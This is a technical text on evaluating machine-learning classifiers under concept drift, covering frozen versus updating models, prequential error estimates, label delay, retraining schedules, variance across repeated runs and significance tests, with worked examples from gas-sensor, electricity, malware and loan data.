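Measuring robustness is meaningless when the training set is much smaller. *Drift Happens* tests 21 models that classify yearbook portraits by sex, with training data that begin in 1905. The models trained on 1905 alone score between 45% and 51% on later years, which is no better than guessing. Their starting scores are all multiples of 10%, as would happen if each score averaged five training runs tested on two portraits each. The change from start to later years therefore ranges from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 10. Because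 models that haven't learned anything have no accuracy to lose, ranking them by this change would only reflect noise.

The evaluator can detect this problem by retraining the model on half the examples. If the starting score drops noticeably, the full set is probably too small too. In a simulation, the evaluator can fix this by generating more examples of the first concept. With real data, the evaluator can lengthen the window, though a longer window may cover more than one concept.

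### Classes that have not appeared yet

A frozen classifier never predicts a class missing from its training data, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of test examples from classes in that data. In the gas data, batches 3 to 5 contain no toluene, but 20.3% of batch 6 is toluene. A model trained on batch 5 can therefore score at most 79.7% on batch 6. The SVM scored 42.5%, so toluene accounts for about 20 of its 57.5 points of error. On the other five gases, it was right 53% of the time.

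Batch 1 includes toluene, but the class drops out of the training data when the training window moves forward. An evaluator who looked only at average accuracy would not notice, but the true positive rate for the missing class would be exactly zero. The evaluator can extend the window until it includes a minimum number of examples from every class. If deployment wouldn't allow that, it is best to report the share of unseen classes and the accuracy on the known classes separately.

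In a task with two classes, a familiar class can come to include new kinds of example. For malware, Chow and colleagues calculate the "family overlap", the share of malware in the test set whose family also occurs in the training set. When they trained on data from 2014, the overlap decreased in the Transcendent data set as new families replaced old ones, but showed no clear trend in the APIGraph data set. All five detectors also scored higher on APIGraph. The two data sets differ in several other ways, such as the app stores their malware came from, so family overlap probably explains only part of the difference in scores.

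### Settings tuned on early data

Choosing a model's settings on the early batches can also make it fragile, even if those settings work well on those batches. The SVM has a setting γ that controls how quickly the similarity between two examples, e^(−γd²), decreases with the distance d between them. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the γ that worked best within each batch, including 0.031 for batch 1, 0.25 for batch 4 and 0.00098 for batch 6. The largest of these is 256 times the smallest, yet each gives an accuracy of at least 98.8% within its own batch.

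The difference matters when the sensors drift. Suppose the evaluator scales each feature to run from −1 to 1 in batch 1 and applies the same scaling to later batches, as *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* (2021) does. This is correct for a frozen model, but later values may fall outside the range. If each of the 128 features shifts by 1, an example moves by a squared distance of 128.

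| Setting | Similarity between an example and its shifted copy |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.031, best within batch 1 | e^(−4) = 0.02 |
| γ = 0.00098, best within batch 6 | e^(−0.125) = 0.88 |

With the first setting, the shifted example resembles almost none of the stored ones, so the SVM gives nearly the same answer whatever the gas. With the second, the stored examples still influence the answer, although it may be wrong. Cross-validation within batch 1 can't reveal this difference, because none of its examples have shifted.

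A setting that varies widely from window to window is a sign that the early data were not enough to determine it. The usual remedy is to tune within the training window, as Pendlebury and colleagues did, but a one-batch window is often too short for this. An experimenter who generates the streams can instead choose the settings on separate pilot streams and keep them fixed for the real test.

Using labels from the test batches does not solve the problem. The 2026 study of knowledge distillation randomly splits each later batch into a validation half and a test half 30 times, and chooses its main setting by the average accuracy on the 30 validation halves. Across the 30 splits, practically every measurement is used both to choose the setting and to test the model. A device calibrated only at the start would have no labels from later batches. The study reports accuracy gains of up to 18% relative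 to a plain network, but some of that gain may come from the tuning, because the plain network has no such setting to tune.

### Training-set size confounded with age

Suppose a stream never changes, and a learner trained on n examples has an accuracy of 90 − 2,000/n percent. Each batch has 500 examples. A model trained on batch 1 scores 86% on batch 10, and a model trained on batches 1 to 8 scores 89.5%. The first model scores 3.5 points lower because it had less training data, but an evaluator could wrongly conclude that it had lost accuracy with age.

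The gas sensor comparison has this flaw, because the preceding batch contains 1,146 measurements on average and batch 1 contains 445. The difference is greatest for test batch 8, where the preceding batch contains 3,613. But size can't explain the whole gap in accuracy. The SVM scored 56.4% on batch 5 after training on the 161 measurements of batch 4, compared with 18.3% after training on batch 1, which is nearly three times as large. It also scored higher on batch 9 after training on the 294 measurements of batch 8 than after training on batch 1.

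To check for this problem, the evaluator can retrain the model on a random sample of the larger training set that is the same size as the smaller one. Any remaining difference is not due to training set size.

### A table of training time against test time

A fuller remedy for most of these problems is to train a model at every date and test each model on every date. *Drift Happens* calls the resulting table a drift matrix. Each row is a training date and each column a test date. For the yearbook portraits, the results depend heavily on the row:

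| Models trained through | Convolutional networks | Pretrained encoders |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | lose 16.7 points | lose 21.4 points |
| 1978 | gain 5.3 points | gain 4.4 points |
| Average over all years, by model | lose 12.3 to 13.9 points | lose 7.9 to 10.4 points |

Convolutional networks learn local patterns in the images. The encoders were pretrained on other data, and only their final layer learns from the portraits. The encoders are steadier on average than the convolutional networks, but they lose more from 1944. The portraits from 1978 were hard to classify, so the starting scores were low, and the gains from that year don't mean that the models improved with age.

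In this study, each model trains on all the data up to its date, so later models also have more data. To separate age from size, the evaluator has to keep the size of the training set fixed:

1. Choose a number n of training examples that every batch can supply, with some left over for testing.
2. Draw n examples from each batch, with the same number from each class if possible.
3. Choose the settings by the same procedure for every batch, using only its training examples.
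4. Train a new model on each set, freeze it, and score it on the held-back examples of every batch.
5. Repeat the table with a different n, to see whether the conclusions depend on it.

Ten batches require ten models and 100 scores. In the two-feature example, with one training batch per model, the whole table reduces to four cells:

| Trained on | Tested on batches 1 to 3 | Tested on batches 4 to 10 |
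|---|---|---|
| Any one of batches 1 to 3 | 95% | 70% |
| Any one of batches 4 to 10 | 80% | 80% |

The first row shows that a frozen model's score falls by 25 points. The last column compares old and new models on the same test data, so a change in difficulty or prevalence can't explain the 10-point difference between them. The diagonal, from 95% at the top left to 80% at the bottom right, shows how much harder the task became. An evaluator with this table would see why the four earlier conclusions disagreed.

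Scores in the same row of the table share a model and scores in the same column share test data, so the 100 cells amount to far fewer than 100 independent results. The fixed size must also be small enough for the smallest batch. For the gas data, including all ten batches means leaving out toluene and using at most 12 measurements of each remaining gas, and using all 12 leaves none for testing in batch 4. Keeping all six gases, with at least 29 measurements of each, leaves only batches 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The table is much easier to build in a simulation because a generator can produce as many examples as needed from every concept.

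Fixing n is also slightly artificial, since a real team would rarely throw data away. If the aim is to predict such a team's results, a second table with growing windows is more realistic, and the fixed-size table then helps to explain it.

### When early training is the right choice

Sometimes deployment does begin with the first batch. A manufacturer may calibrate a gas sensor in the laboratory, sell it, and never receive another label. Training on batch 1 then shows how long that instrument's calibration lasts. The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues froze after its first month is a similar case.

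The training set should then match what would be available on the day of deployment, allowing for any delay in getting labels. If the manufacturer would take 5,000 calibration measurements, a test that trains the model on only 445 is too pessimistic. The model's settings must also be based on data that exist on that day, which could include records from older instruments.

One early window is only one example of a deployment. The gas data come from a single sensor array, so they can't show how much calibration life varies between arrays. In a simulation, the experimenter can generate many streams, start each at a random point in the sequence of concepts, and train a model on the first batch of each. Averaging the results estimates how well a newly deployed model typically performs, without relying on a single start that may be unusual.

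## Comparing the frozen model with models that keep learning

A reference model retrained on data from the later period shows how much accuracy a frozen model has lost by going out of date, but nobody has that data when the period begins. A team deciding whether to build an updating system needs to know how a model would have done if it had learned from each label as it arrived. The evaluator measures this by running a frozen model and an updating one over the same later batches.

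### Testing a model while it learns

In prequential evaluation, also called test-then-train, the evaluator repeats four steps for every example:

1. Give the model the input without its label and record the prediction.
2. When the label arrives, record the error e, which is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right.
3. Update the running error rate.
4. Let the model train on the example, then move on to the next one.

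A model tested in batches predicts a whole batch before it learns from any of it, so the batch size affects the score. Suppose a SEA stream switches from function 1 to function 3, which lowers an outdated classifier's accuracy by 6 percentage points, and a learner needs 200 new examples to recover. The learner makes about 12 extra errors when tested one example at a time, and about 60 when tested in batches of 1,000 with the switch at the start of a batch.

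The alternative to freezing the model is periodic hold-out testing, in which the model keeps training and the evaluator scores its current version at regular intervals on examples kept out of training. *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification* (Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet) describes taking these examples from alternating windows of the stream, one for training and the next for testing. If the windows are equally long, the model never learns from half the stream. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci, 2022) instead describes a separate test set that the evaluator refreshes to match the current concept.

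### Three ways to average the errors

The running error rate after example i can take three forms:

- Whole history: P(i) = (e₁ + … + eᵢ)/i
- Sliding window: the same average over only the last w errors
- Fading factor α, slightly below 1: P(i) = S(i)/N(i), where S(i) = eᵢ + α S(i−1) and N(i) = 1 + α N(i−1), both starting from 0

With fading, an error made k examples ago has weight αᵏ. The computer has to store only S and N, whereas a sliding window requires the last w errors. Here are all three for a learner that starts badly, settles down, and then meets a new concept after example 8:

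| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole history | 100% | 100% | 67% | 75% | 60% | 50% | 43% | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| Window of 4 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Fading, α = 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 59% | 73% | 51% | 37% | 28% | 21% | 39% | 53% |

After example 8, the whole-history average error is still 38%, although the last four predictions were right. This average is pessimistic because it includes mistakes the model made when it had hardly begun to learn. If a learner gets half of its first 500 examples wrong and 10% of the rest, its average error is 20% after 2,000 examples, 12% after 10,000 and 10.2% after 100,000.

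After a change, the whole-history average is too optimistic instead. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 16% after 50,000 examples, the average has only reached 10.5% at example 55,000, while the average over the last 1,000 examples is about 16%.

Gama and colleagues, in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, proved that the choice of error estimate makes no difference in the long run on a stationary stream, provided that the examples are independent and the learner gets arbitrarily close to the Bayes error given enough data. The hold-out error, the whole-history average and the sliding-window average all converge to the Bayes error, and the fading average does so approximately. Early mistakes still count in the whole-history average, but their share of it approaches zero as the stream grows.

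The window result holds only if the window is large and the stream is long. At a 10% error rate, the estimate from a window of 1,000 examples has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, however long the stream runs. A fading average with fading factor α is about as precise as a plain average of (1 + α)/(1 − α) examples, which is 1,999 for α = 0.999.

Later work has mostly questioned this approach's assumptions. In *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014) object that it implicitly assumes independent examples. Prati and de Faria measured the effect of dependence by tracking a frozen classifier's errors on the Australian electricity data with α = 0.98. If the errors were independent, the resulting average would be as precise as a mean over 99 examples. Its variance was 8.8 times as large as independence would give,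 so it was only as precise as a mean over about 11. On a stream of airline flights, the factor was 1.04. Some of the increase on the electricity data may come from real drift, which their calculation can't separate from dependence.

Prati and de Faria also fade the true and false positive rates separately and update each one only when an example of its class arrives, so a change in prevalence doesn't shift either rate on average.

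### Is a static split any use?

Bifet, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Online Evaluation of Big Data Stream Classifiers*, write that it is "no use" to train a classifier on a large block of a stream and test it on what follows without letting it keep learning. The test examples could come millions of examples after the training data, and the features that mattered during training may no longer matter. Haug and colleagues agree that a single split can't evaluate an online learner, and add that it is hard to choose where to split a potentially infinite stream.

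This objection applies to learners that will be updated in use. But some models stay frozen because labels never arrive or every new version needs approval. The static split matches how those models will be used.

The frozen score is also needed to measure how much updating helps. In the invented example of two spam filters at the start, updating on every batch raised filter A's score by nine points and filter B's by three. A team with filter B could not tell from the prequential scores alone how little it gains by labelling mail all year.

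As in the gas sensor comparison, part of such a gain may come from more data rather than newer data. With a generator, the experimenter can check this by training another frozen model on the original window plus extra examples of the old concept, equal in number to the new-concept examples the updating model has received.

Haug and colleagues also criticise periodic hold-out tests for giving only snapshots of performance. A score may not reflect performance just before or after the test, and a short-lived concept can begin and end between two tests. If the evaluator tests every 10,000 examples, a concept that lasts for 3,000 has only a 30% chance of being present during a test. Haug and colleagues would use hold-out tests only when both the data and the model are known to be stable.

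That objection seems too strict for simulated streams, because the experimenter knows where the changes are and can test around them with fresh examples of the current concept. A hold-out set of 10,000 such examples measures one version of the model with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points at a 10% error rate. A prequential window of 10,000 is equally precise, but it averages over 10,000 successive versions, which blurs the recovery after a change. The objection still holds for real data, because the evaluator can't be sure that a hold-out set belongs to the current concept.

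Published prequential scores can also be hard to compare. Haug and colleagues collected the accuracy reported in five papers for one standard method, the Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as examples arrive). On a data set of forest types, accuracy ranged from 66.8% to 80.3%, which they attribute to differences in how the papers ran their evaluations. A frozen model's score should therefore never be compared with an updating model's score from another paper.

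### Giving both models the same conditions

Both models should begin with the same training window, and the evaluator should start counting errors for both at the same test batch. If the updating model starts untrained and its average error covers the whole stream, its early mistakes count against it, but those the frozen model made during training do not.

*AIBL* (2026) tests a learner that classifies by retrieving stored examples, and it splits its data in a way that suits this comparison. Of the 45,312 half-hourly records in the electricity data, it uses the first 5,000 to initialise the preprocessing and the memory, the next 5,000 to select the settings, and the remaining 35,312 for test-then-train evaluation. A frozen model could use the same first 10,000 records and be tested on the same 35,312.

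Tuning must also be equal for both models. An updating learner has settings that a frozen one lacks, such as its window length or rate of forgetting. Choosing these settings by the prequential score over the whole stream is tuning on the test data, even though the model predicts each example before training on its label.

The comparison should also include two trivial baselines that ignore the inputs. One always predicts the majority class, so its accuracy is that class's share of the examples. The other repeats the last label, so its accuracy is the chance that two consecutive labels agree. If the examples are independent and a share π is positive, that chance is π² + (1 − π)², which never exceeds the majority-class baseline's accuracy, but it can be far higher if the examples are dependent.

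The electricity data show why this matters. The task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall, and by January 2013 the data had featured in more than 40 experiments on concept drift. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, ran eleven learners from MOA on them:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leveraging bagging (best of the eleven) | 88.6% |
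| Adaptive Hoeffding option tree | 86.7% |
| Repeat the last label | 85.3% |
| The other nine learners | 70.6% to 84.9% |
| Majority class | 57.5% |

Only two of the eleven did better than repeating the last label. Žliobaitė gathered 17 accuracies from the literature, of which six were higher than 85.3%, including one measured on only part of the data.

Žliobaitė also showed that useless adaptation can raise accuracy on these data. One such program ignores the inputs, predicts the most common label since its last restart, and restarts at random. It scores 58% if it never restarts and 85% if it restarts after every example, which amounts to repeating the last label. Its accuracy rises as these false alarms become more frequent, so high accuracy on these data is poor evidence that a learner can detect drift.

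On these data, an updating model has an advantage over a frozen one because it trains on yesterday's labels. This advantage has little to do with the frozen model going out of date. One remedy is to give both models the previous label as an input, as Žliobaitė and colleagues do in their temporally augmented classifier. The frozen model could then score 85% by copying that label, without learning anything new.

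They also propose correcting a classifier's output directly. For each class, the correction multiplies the classifier's probability by

P(this class | previous label) / P(this class)

and the results can then be rescaled to add up to 1. In the electricity data, 42.5% of labels are "up". Given how often labels repeat, an "up" follows another "up" about 83% of the time. Suppose the classifier gives "up" a probability of 30% and the last label was "up". The two products are 0.30 × 0.83/0.425 = 0.58 for "up" and 0.70 × 0.17/0.575 = 0.21 for "down", so the corrected probability of "up" is 73%. Only the two rates have to come from past labels, so a frozen classifier can use the correction as long as it receives each label in time.

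### When labels arrive late

Repeating the last label has an advantage only when that label is available immediately. Grzenda and colleagues adapted the electricity data so that models had to predict at least 24 hours ahead. A model that keeps learning can revise its prediction for an example until the label arrives, so they scored both the first prediction and the last.

| Method | First prediction | Last prediction |
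|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 49.8% | 85.4% |
| Majority class | 57.5% | 57.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 53.4% | 54.3% |
| Hoeffding tree | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive random forest | 57.0% | 68.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 71.6% |

The rule of repeating the last label does far better than any learner on the last prediction, but it is the worst method on the first. The adaptive random forest does slightly worse on the first prediction than always predicting the majority class. Different methods made the best first and last predictions on five of the six streams in the study.

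A frozen model's first and last predictions for a given instance are identical, so scoring an updating model on its last prediction exaggerates the benefit of updating. Someone who must buy electricity a day ahead can use only the first prediction. A bus stop sign, one of Grzenda and colleagues' examples, can show revised predictions until the bus arrives, so an average score over the whole waiting time suits it better.

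Delays hurt an updating model more on some streams than on others. In *When Does Oversampling Help?*, longer delays lowered the scores on the electricity, forest and network-intrusion data, but hardly changed them on two streams in which a drift detector had found at most one change. Among the streams where scores fell, the number of detected changes didn't predict the size of the drop. The study attributes this to how far each change moved the boundary between classes, which its detector did not measure.

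Late labels can distort test results if the evaluator scores only examples whose labels have arrived. Suppose labels for positives arrive 60 examples late and labels for negatives arrive 5 examples late. Among the latest 100 examples, with 20% positives, about 8 of the 20 positives and 76 of the 80 negatives have labels. For a classifier that catches 90% of positives and flags 5% of negatives, the measured precision is 7.2/(7.2 + 3.8) = 65%, while its true precision is 82%.

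The measured true positive rate should only lag the true value, because it is calculated from positives alone. Prati and de Faria report a run with these delays in which the measured rate was 0.859 when the true rate was 0.711. But that measured rate was an average over the equivalent of about 20 positives, so a gap this large could easily be chance. In a related simulation with 200 runs, the average error was only −0.003, and their correction for missing labels worsened this to +0.055.

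The distortion is much larger when the model's decisions determine which labels exist. Suppose 100 loan applicants would default, and a model rejects 80 of them. The lender sees the 20 defaults among the loans it approved. If it also grants a tenth of the rejected loans as a check, it sees 8 more. The model's true positive rate then appears to be 8/28, or 29%, instead of 80%.

Prati and de Faria simulated a lender of this kind. The measured rate was 43 points too low on average, and their correction brought it to within about a point of the true rate. On real card transactions with simulated checks, the correction reduced the error from 42 points to 1 when labels arrived immediately, but only to 14 when they arrived late.

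If models were scored only on the labels their decisions reveal, two models that make different decisions would be scored on different samples. In a simulation, the evaluator should score both models on every example and let delays and missing labels restrict only what the models learn from.

### How often to retrain

Some schedules, such as retraining once a year, fall between freezing a model and updating it with every example. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four schedules on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. The model, a set of boosted decision trees, predicts whether a borrower will default. All four schedules began with loans from before 2010, and each of the nine years from 2010 to 2018 was a test window.

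The team recalibrated the model by adjusting its predicted probabilities to the previous year's outcomes, without changing the model itself. It retrained by fitting a new model to the previous three years of data. Under the triggered schedule, the team did either or both, depending on how far the inputs had shifted and how well the model was performing. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and the actual default rate.

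| Schedule | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

Yearly retraining raised AUC by 0.053 compared with the frozen model in the first row. Recalibration did not change AUC, as expected, because it preserves the ranking of borrowers. The triggered schedule retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years, and achieved 62% of the gain from yearly retraining. The study counts 5 units for each retraining and 1 for each recalibration, so the total for the triggered schedule would be 7 units, not the 12 listed. The extra 5 units may be for the initial training, which the study does not count for the other schedules.

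The result for the triggered schedule is probably too good. Rahman and Tabassum built its thresholds from the drift observed in the test years, tried 69 pairs, and kept the pair with the steadiest scores within a cost limit. They did not tune yearly retraining, which used a fixed three-year window. A fairer design would choose the thresholds on the first few years and compare the schedules on the rest.

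A more serious problem is that the experiment ignores label delay. The model tested on 2015 loans learned from loans issued in 2012 to 2014, but a loan issued in December 2014 has had no time to default by January 2015. If outcomes took three years to become known, the newest usable loans would date from 2011. Both retraining schedules would then use much older data, and the advantage of 0.053 could shrink considerably.

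The frozen model also learned from only the first two and a half years of the record, so some of its deficit may be due to its small training set rather than its age.

Rahman and Tabassum's main claim concerns how steady performance is under each schedule. They add the changes in AUC and calibration error from one year to the next, and the average is lowest for the triggered schedule (0.029, against 0.031 for yearly retraining and 0.032 for never updating). With nine years of data, these differences are too small to rank the schedules. The 95% intervals overlap almost completely, and the method used to calculate them is doubtful because it draws years at random, which scrambles the order that the measure depends on. The frozen model's value of 0.032 falls just outside its interval of 0.033 to 0.078.

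## Repeating runs, averaging them and comparing classifiers

Nine yearly scores were too few to rank Rahman and Tabassum's retraining schedules. An experimenter using a stream generator can repeat the whole comparison as often as computing resources allow, but how much this helps depends on what changes between runs.

### What changes between runs

| What is new in each run | What the spread between runs measures |
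|---|---|
| The learner's seed (starting weights, order of training examples) | luck in training on this one stream |
| The stream | how much results vary over the streams this generator can produce |
| The split of a fixed data set | luck in dividing these particular examples |

Suppose an experimenter generates S streams and trains the learner with R different seeds on each. If σ_stream is the standard deviation between streams and σ_seed the one between seeds on the same stream, the variance of the overall average is

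σ_stream²/S + σ_seed²/(S × R)

More seeds shrink only the second term. The four designs below have a standard deviation of 4 points between streams and 1 point between seeds. The third column is the standard deviation of all the runs divided by the square root of their number.

| Design | Runs | Standard error that the runs suggest | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stream, 10 seeds | 10 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
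| 10 streams, 1 seed each | 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 streams, 10 seeds each | 100 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 streams, 1 seed each | 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The 0.3 in the first row is correct for that one stream, but too small by a factor of 13 for the generator's streams in general. For a fixed number of runs, using a new stream and a new learner seed every time is best, except in a small pilot that uses two or more seeds per stream to show how large each part of the variance is. The variance among runs on the same stream estimates σ_seed², and the variance among the stream averages estimates σ_stream² + σ_seed²/R.

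If every run has its own test examples, the spread between runs already includes the standard error from the size of the test batch, so it doesn't need to be added separately.

Results often vary more because of differences in the data than because of randomness in training. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) found this when it compared random splitting with randomness in training, and also found that the latter affected neural networks more than tree-based methods. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured the variation from maps and seeds separately for small networks that learn to find an object in a grid world. Reveron-Fonseca trained each network with 30 seeds, tested it on 64 maps and replayed the tests three times. For the simpler network, the standard deviation was 30 points between maps and 6 between seeds. A map here corresponds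 to a stream. With 64 maps, the network's average success on new maps is uncertain by about 7 points either way, however many seeds are used. Reducing this to 5 points would take about 140 maps.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend varying several sources of randomness at once, including the data sample and the starting weights. The ideal experiment would also retune the settings in every run, which takes a lot of computation. They found that a design using 1/51 of the computation came closer to this ideal when it varied more sources.

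### What an average hides

If the change point differs between runs, averaging the accuracy curves can turn an abrupt drop into a gradual one. Take a perfect frozen classifier on five SEA streams, where the switch from function 1 to function 3 comes one batch later each time:

| Batch | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 90% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Run 2 | 90% | 90% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
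| Run 3 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Run 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 84% | 84% |
| Run 5 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| Average | 90% | 88.8% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.2% | 84% |

The average falls by 1.2 points per batch, which happened in none of the runs. The distortion would be even greater for an updating model that lost 6 points for one batch and then recovered, because its average curve would show a dip of 1.2 points lasting five batches. The experimenter knows where each change is, and can fix this by counting batches from the change point before averaging and drawing the individual curves faintly behind the average.

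Averages also go wrong when the runs fall into two groups. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. Its classifiers locate a person in a mine from the magnetic field that a smartphone records. In a historic silver mine there were 95 classes, most of them a stretch of gallery plus a walking direction. The score is precision averaged over classes, and guessing gives 1/95, or about 0.01. The study covers 7,003 training runs in two mines, of which 1,288 were repeats that used the same settings and data as another run.

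The team trained one configuration 77 times. In 34 of these runs the network collapsed and always named the same location. The other 43 scored between 0.07 and 0.75. The mean was 0.325, far above chance (t-test, p ≈ 10⁻¹³), but only about 5% of the runs scored between 0.05 and 0.4, so the mean describes almost none of them. Anyone who installed the model from a single run would have had a 44% chance of getting a useless one. This risk isn't visible in the mean or the median, 0.42, but it is in the 5% quantile, the score that 95% of runs exceed, which was 0.0003.

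Even that quantile can miss a rare failure. Another configuration scored around 0.94 in most of its 282 runs but only about 0.70 in eight of them (2.8%), so the 5% quantile was still 0.932. The team had trained this configuration once before, while searching for good settings, and that run scored 0.694. This was the best result among 504 runs tested on a person absent from the training data, yet it was low by chance for this configuration. The logs don't record how the team split the data for the 282 repeats, so the scores are not directly comparable. But when Platte and colleagues rescored the models on the same data, the early run got 0.70, close to the low-scoring runs, while the others got 0.98.

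In the second mine, a former uranium mine, the discrepancy was in the opposite direction. The first run scored 0.825, while 78 repeats with the same settings had a median of 0.648, and nine in ten of them scored between 0.640 and 0.654. This time the logs are not enough to rule out a difference in how the team evaluated the first run. Either way, a mine operator who accepted the system based on that run would have expected a score about 18 points higher than that of a typical repeat.

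Platte and colleagues therefore base acceptance on the 5% quantile of repeated runs and calculate how many runs this takes. By definition, a new run has a 95% chance of scoring above the true 5% quantile. The chance that n independent runs all do so is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59. With 59 runs, the lowest score can therefore serve as a lower bound on the quantile with 95% confidence. With fewer than 59, no such bound exists unless one assumes a shape for the distribution. The 59 runs would take 22 hours on a graphics processor, less than 1% of the computing time of the whole study.

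The same reasoning gives the chance of missing a rare collapse. If 2.8% of runs collapse, there is a 75% chance of seeing no collapse in ten runs and still an 18% chance in 59. It takes about 105 runs to be 95% sure of seeing at least one.

All repeats within one mine shared a single data split, so the bound covers only randomness in training. Training 59 times on one simulated stream has the same limitation. If each of the 59 runs uses its own stream, the bound also covers new streams from the generator.

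### Comparing classifiers on the same streams

A hard stream lowers every classifier's score, as the year 2017 did for most of the malware detectors. It is therefore best to test two classifiers on the same streams and subtract one's score from the other's on each stream. The table below gives invented results for classifiers A and B on eight streams with 1,000 test examples each.

| Stream | A | B | Only A right | Only B right | Difference (points) | Rank of its size |
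|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | 88.0% | 60 | 30 | +3.0 | 7 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 64 | 46 | +1.8 | 5 |
| 3 | 90.7% | 91.0% | 32 | 35 | −0.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 82.2% | 79.8% | 77 | 53 | +2.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 87.6% | 86.4% | 51 | 39 | +1.2 | 4 |
| 6 | 89.6% | 90.2% | 34 | 40 | −0.6 | 2 |
| 7 | 85.1% | 81.5% | 73 | 37 | +3.6 | 8 |
| 8 | 85.9% | 85.0% | 54 | 45 | +0.9 | 3 |
| Mean or total | 87.05% | 85.55% | 445 | 325 | +1.5 | |

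Classifier A's average accuracy is 1.5 points higher. Treating the two columns of accuracies as unrelated gives this lead a standard error of 1.8 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. But the differences on each stream have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, which gives a standard error of 0.53 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 2.75. Testing both classifiers on the same streams gave the same precision as using twelve times as many separate streams.

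The table also shows that A's advantage is largest on the hard streams and that B is slightly better on its two easiest. The average lead doesn't show this pattern, which an experimenter could check by generating more streams of each kind.

Tests of robustness often compare how much each classifier's accuracy falls from the training period to the later batches. The method is still to calculate this fall for each classifier on each stream, then subtract one classifier's fall from the other's.

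### Three significance tests

A significance test gives the probability, called the p-value, that a gap at least this large would appear if the two classifiers were equally good. Most people call a result significant if the p-value is below 5%. Three tests are common in research on data streams, and they give conflicting results for the table above.

McNemar's test uses only the examples that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. If a is the number that only A gets right and b the number that only B gets right, the statistic is (a − b)²/(a + b). For equally accurate classifiers with independent errors, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Here a = 445 and b = 325, so the statistic is 18.7 and the p-value is about 0.002%.

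The sign test counts only which classifier won on each stream. A won on six of the eight. If both classifiers were equally likely to win on each stream, a result at least this uneven in either direction would occur in 74 of the 256 possible outcomes, so the p-value is 29%.

Wilcoxon's signed-rank test also takes the size of each win into account. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of B's wins, which gives 1 + 2 = 3. If every sign were a coin toss, only 5 of the 256 outcomes would give a sum of 3 or less. Doubling this to allow for a lead in the other direction gives 10/256, or 3.9%. B's two wins were the smallest differences in the table, which is why this test finds A better and the sign test doesn't. The test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their centre. Platte and colleagues avoided it for their repeated runs because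 that assumption fails when the runs form two groups.

The two-sided sign test and Wilcoxon's test need at least six streams to reach significance at the 5% level. With five, the p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, even if one classifier wins on all of them.

### Two copies of the same algorithm

Bifet and colleagues tested how often each of these tests reports a difference that isn't there. They trained two random forests that differed only in their random seeds, and compared them on 13 streams, ten synthetic and three real. For each comparison they ran ten copies of each forest in parallel, called folds, and divided the examples among them in one of three ways:

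- Cross-validation: each example tests one fold and trains the other nine.
- Split-validation: each example trains one fold and tests the other nine.
- Bootstrap: each fold gives each example a random weight, which is zero about a third of the time. Examples with zero weight test the fold, and the rest train it.

They repeated this 50 times at a nominal level of 5%. Each cell gives two figures, one for separate test examples and one for prequential testing.

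| Share of comparisons that found a difference | Bootstrap | Cross-validation | Split-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | 71%, 77% | 52%, 80% | 66%, 42% |
| Sign test | 11%, 12% | 11%, 12% | 10%, 9% |
| Wilcoxon's test | 11%, 11% | 11%, 10% | 14%, 19% |

McNemar's test declared the two copies different in 42% to 80% of comparisons, and the other tests did so in 9% to 19%.

The cause is that McNemar's test counts examples, and a stream has a practically unlimited supply of them. Two forests with different seeds are different classifiers, and their true accuracies are never exactly equal. Suppose they differ by 0.2 points and disagree on 5% of examples:

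| Test examples | Expected a − b | Expected a + b | (a − b)²/(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 50 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 5,000 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 80 |

Given enough examples, the test will detect any difference, however small. One of these two forests really is slightly better than the other, so the test would be reasonable for someone who must choose between two finished models, provided that the examples are independent and the size of the gap is also reported. But the result doesn't show which algorithm is better, since new seeds could easily reverse it.

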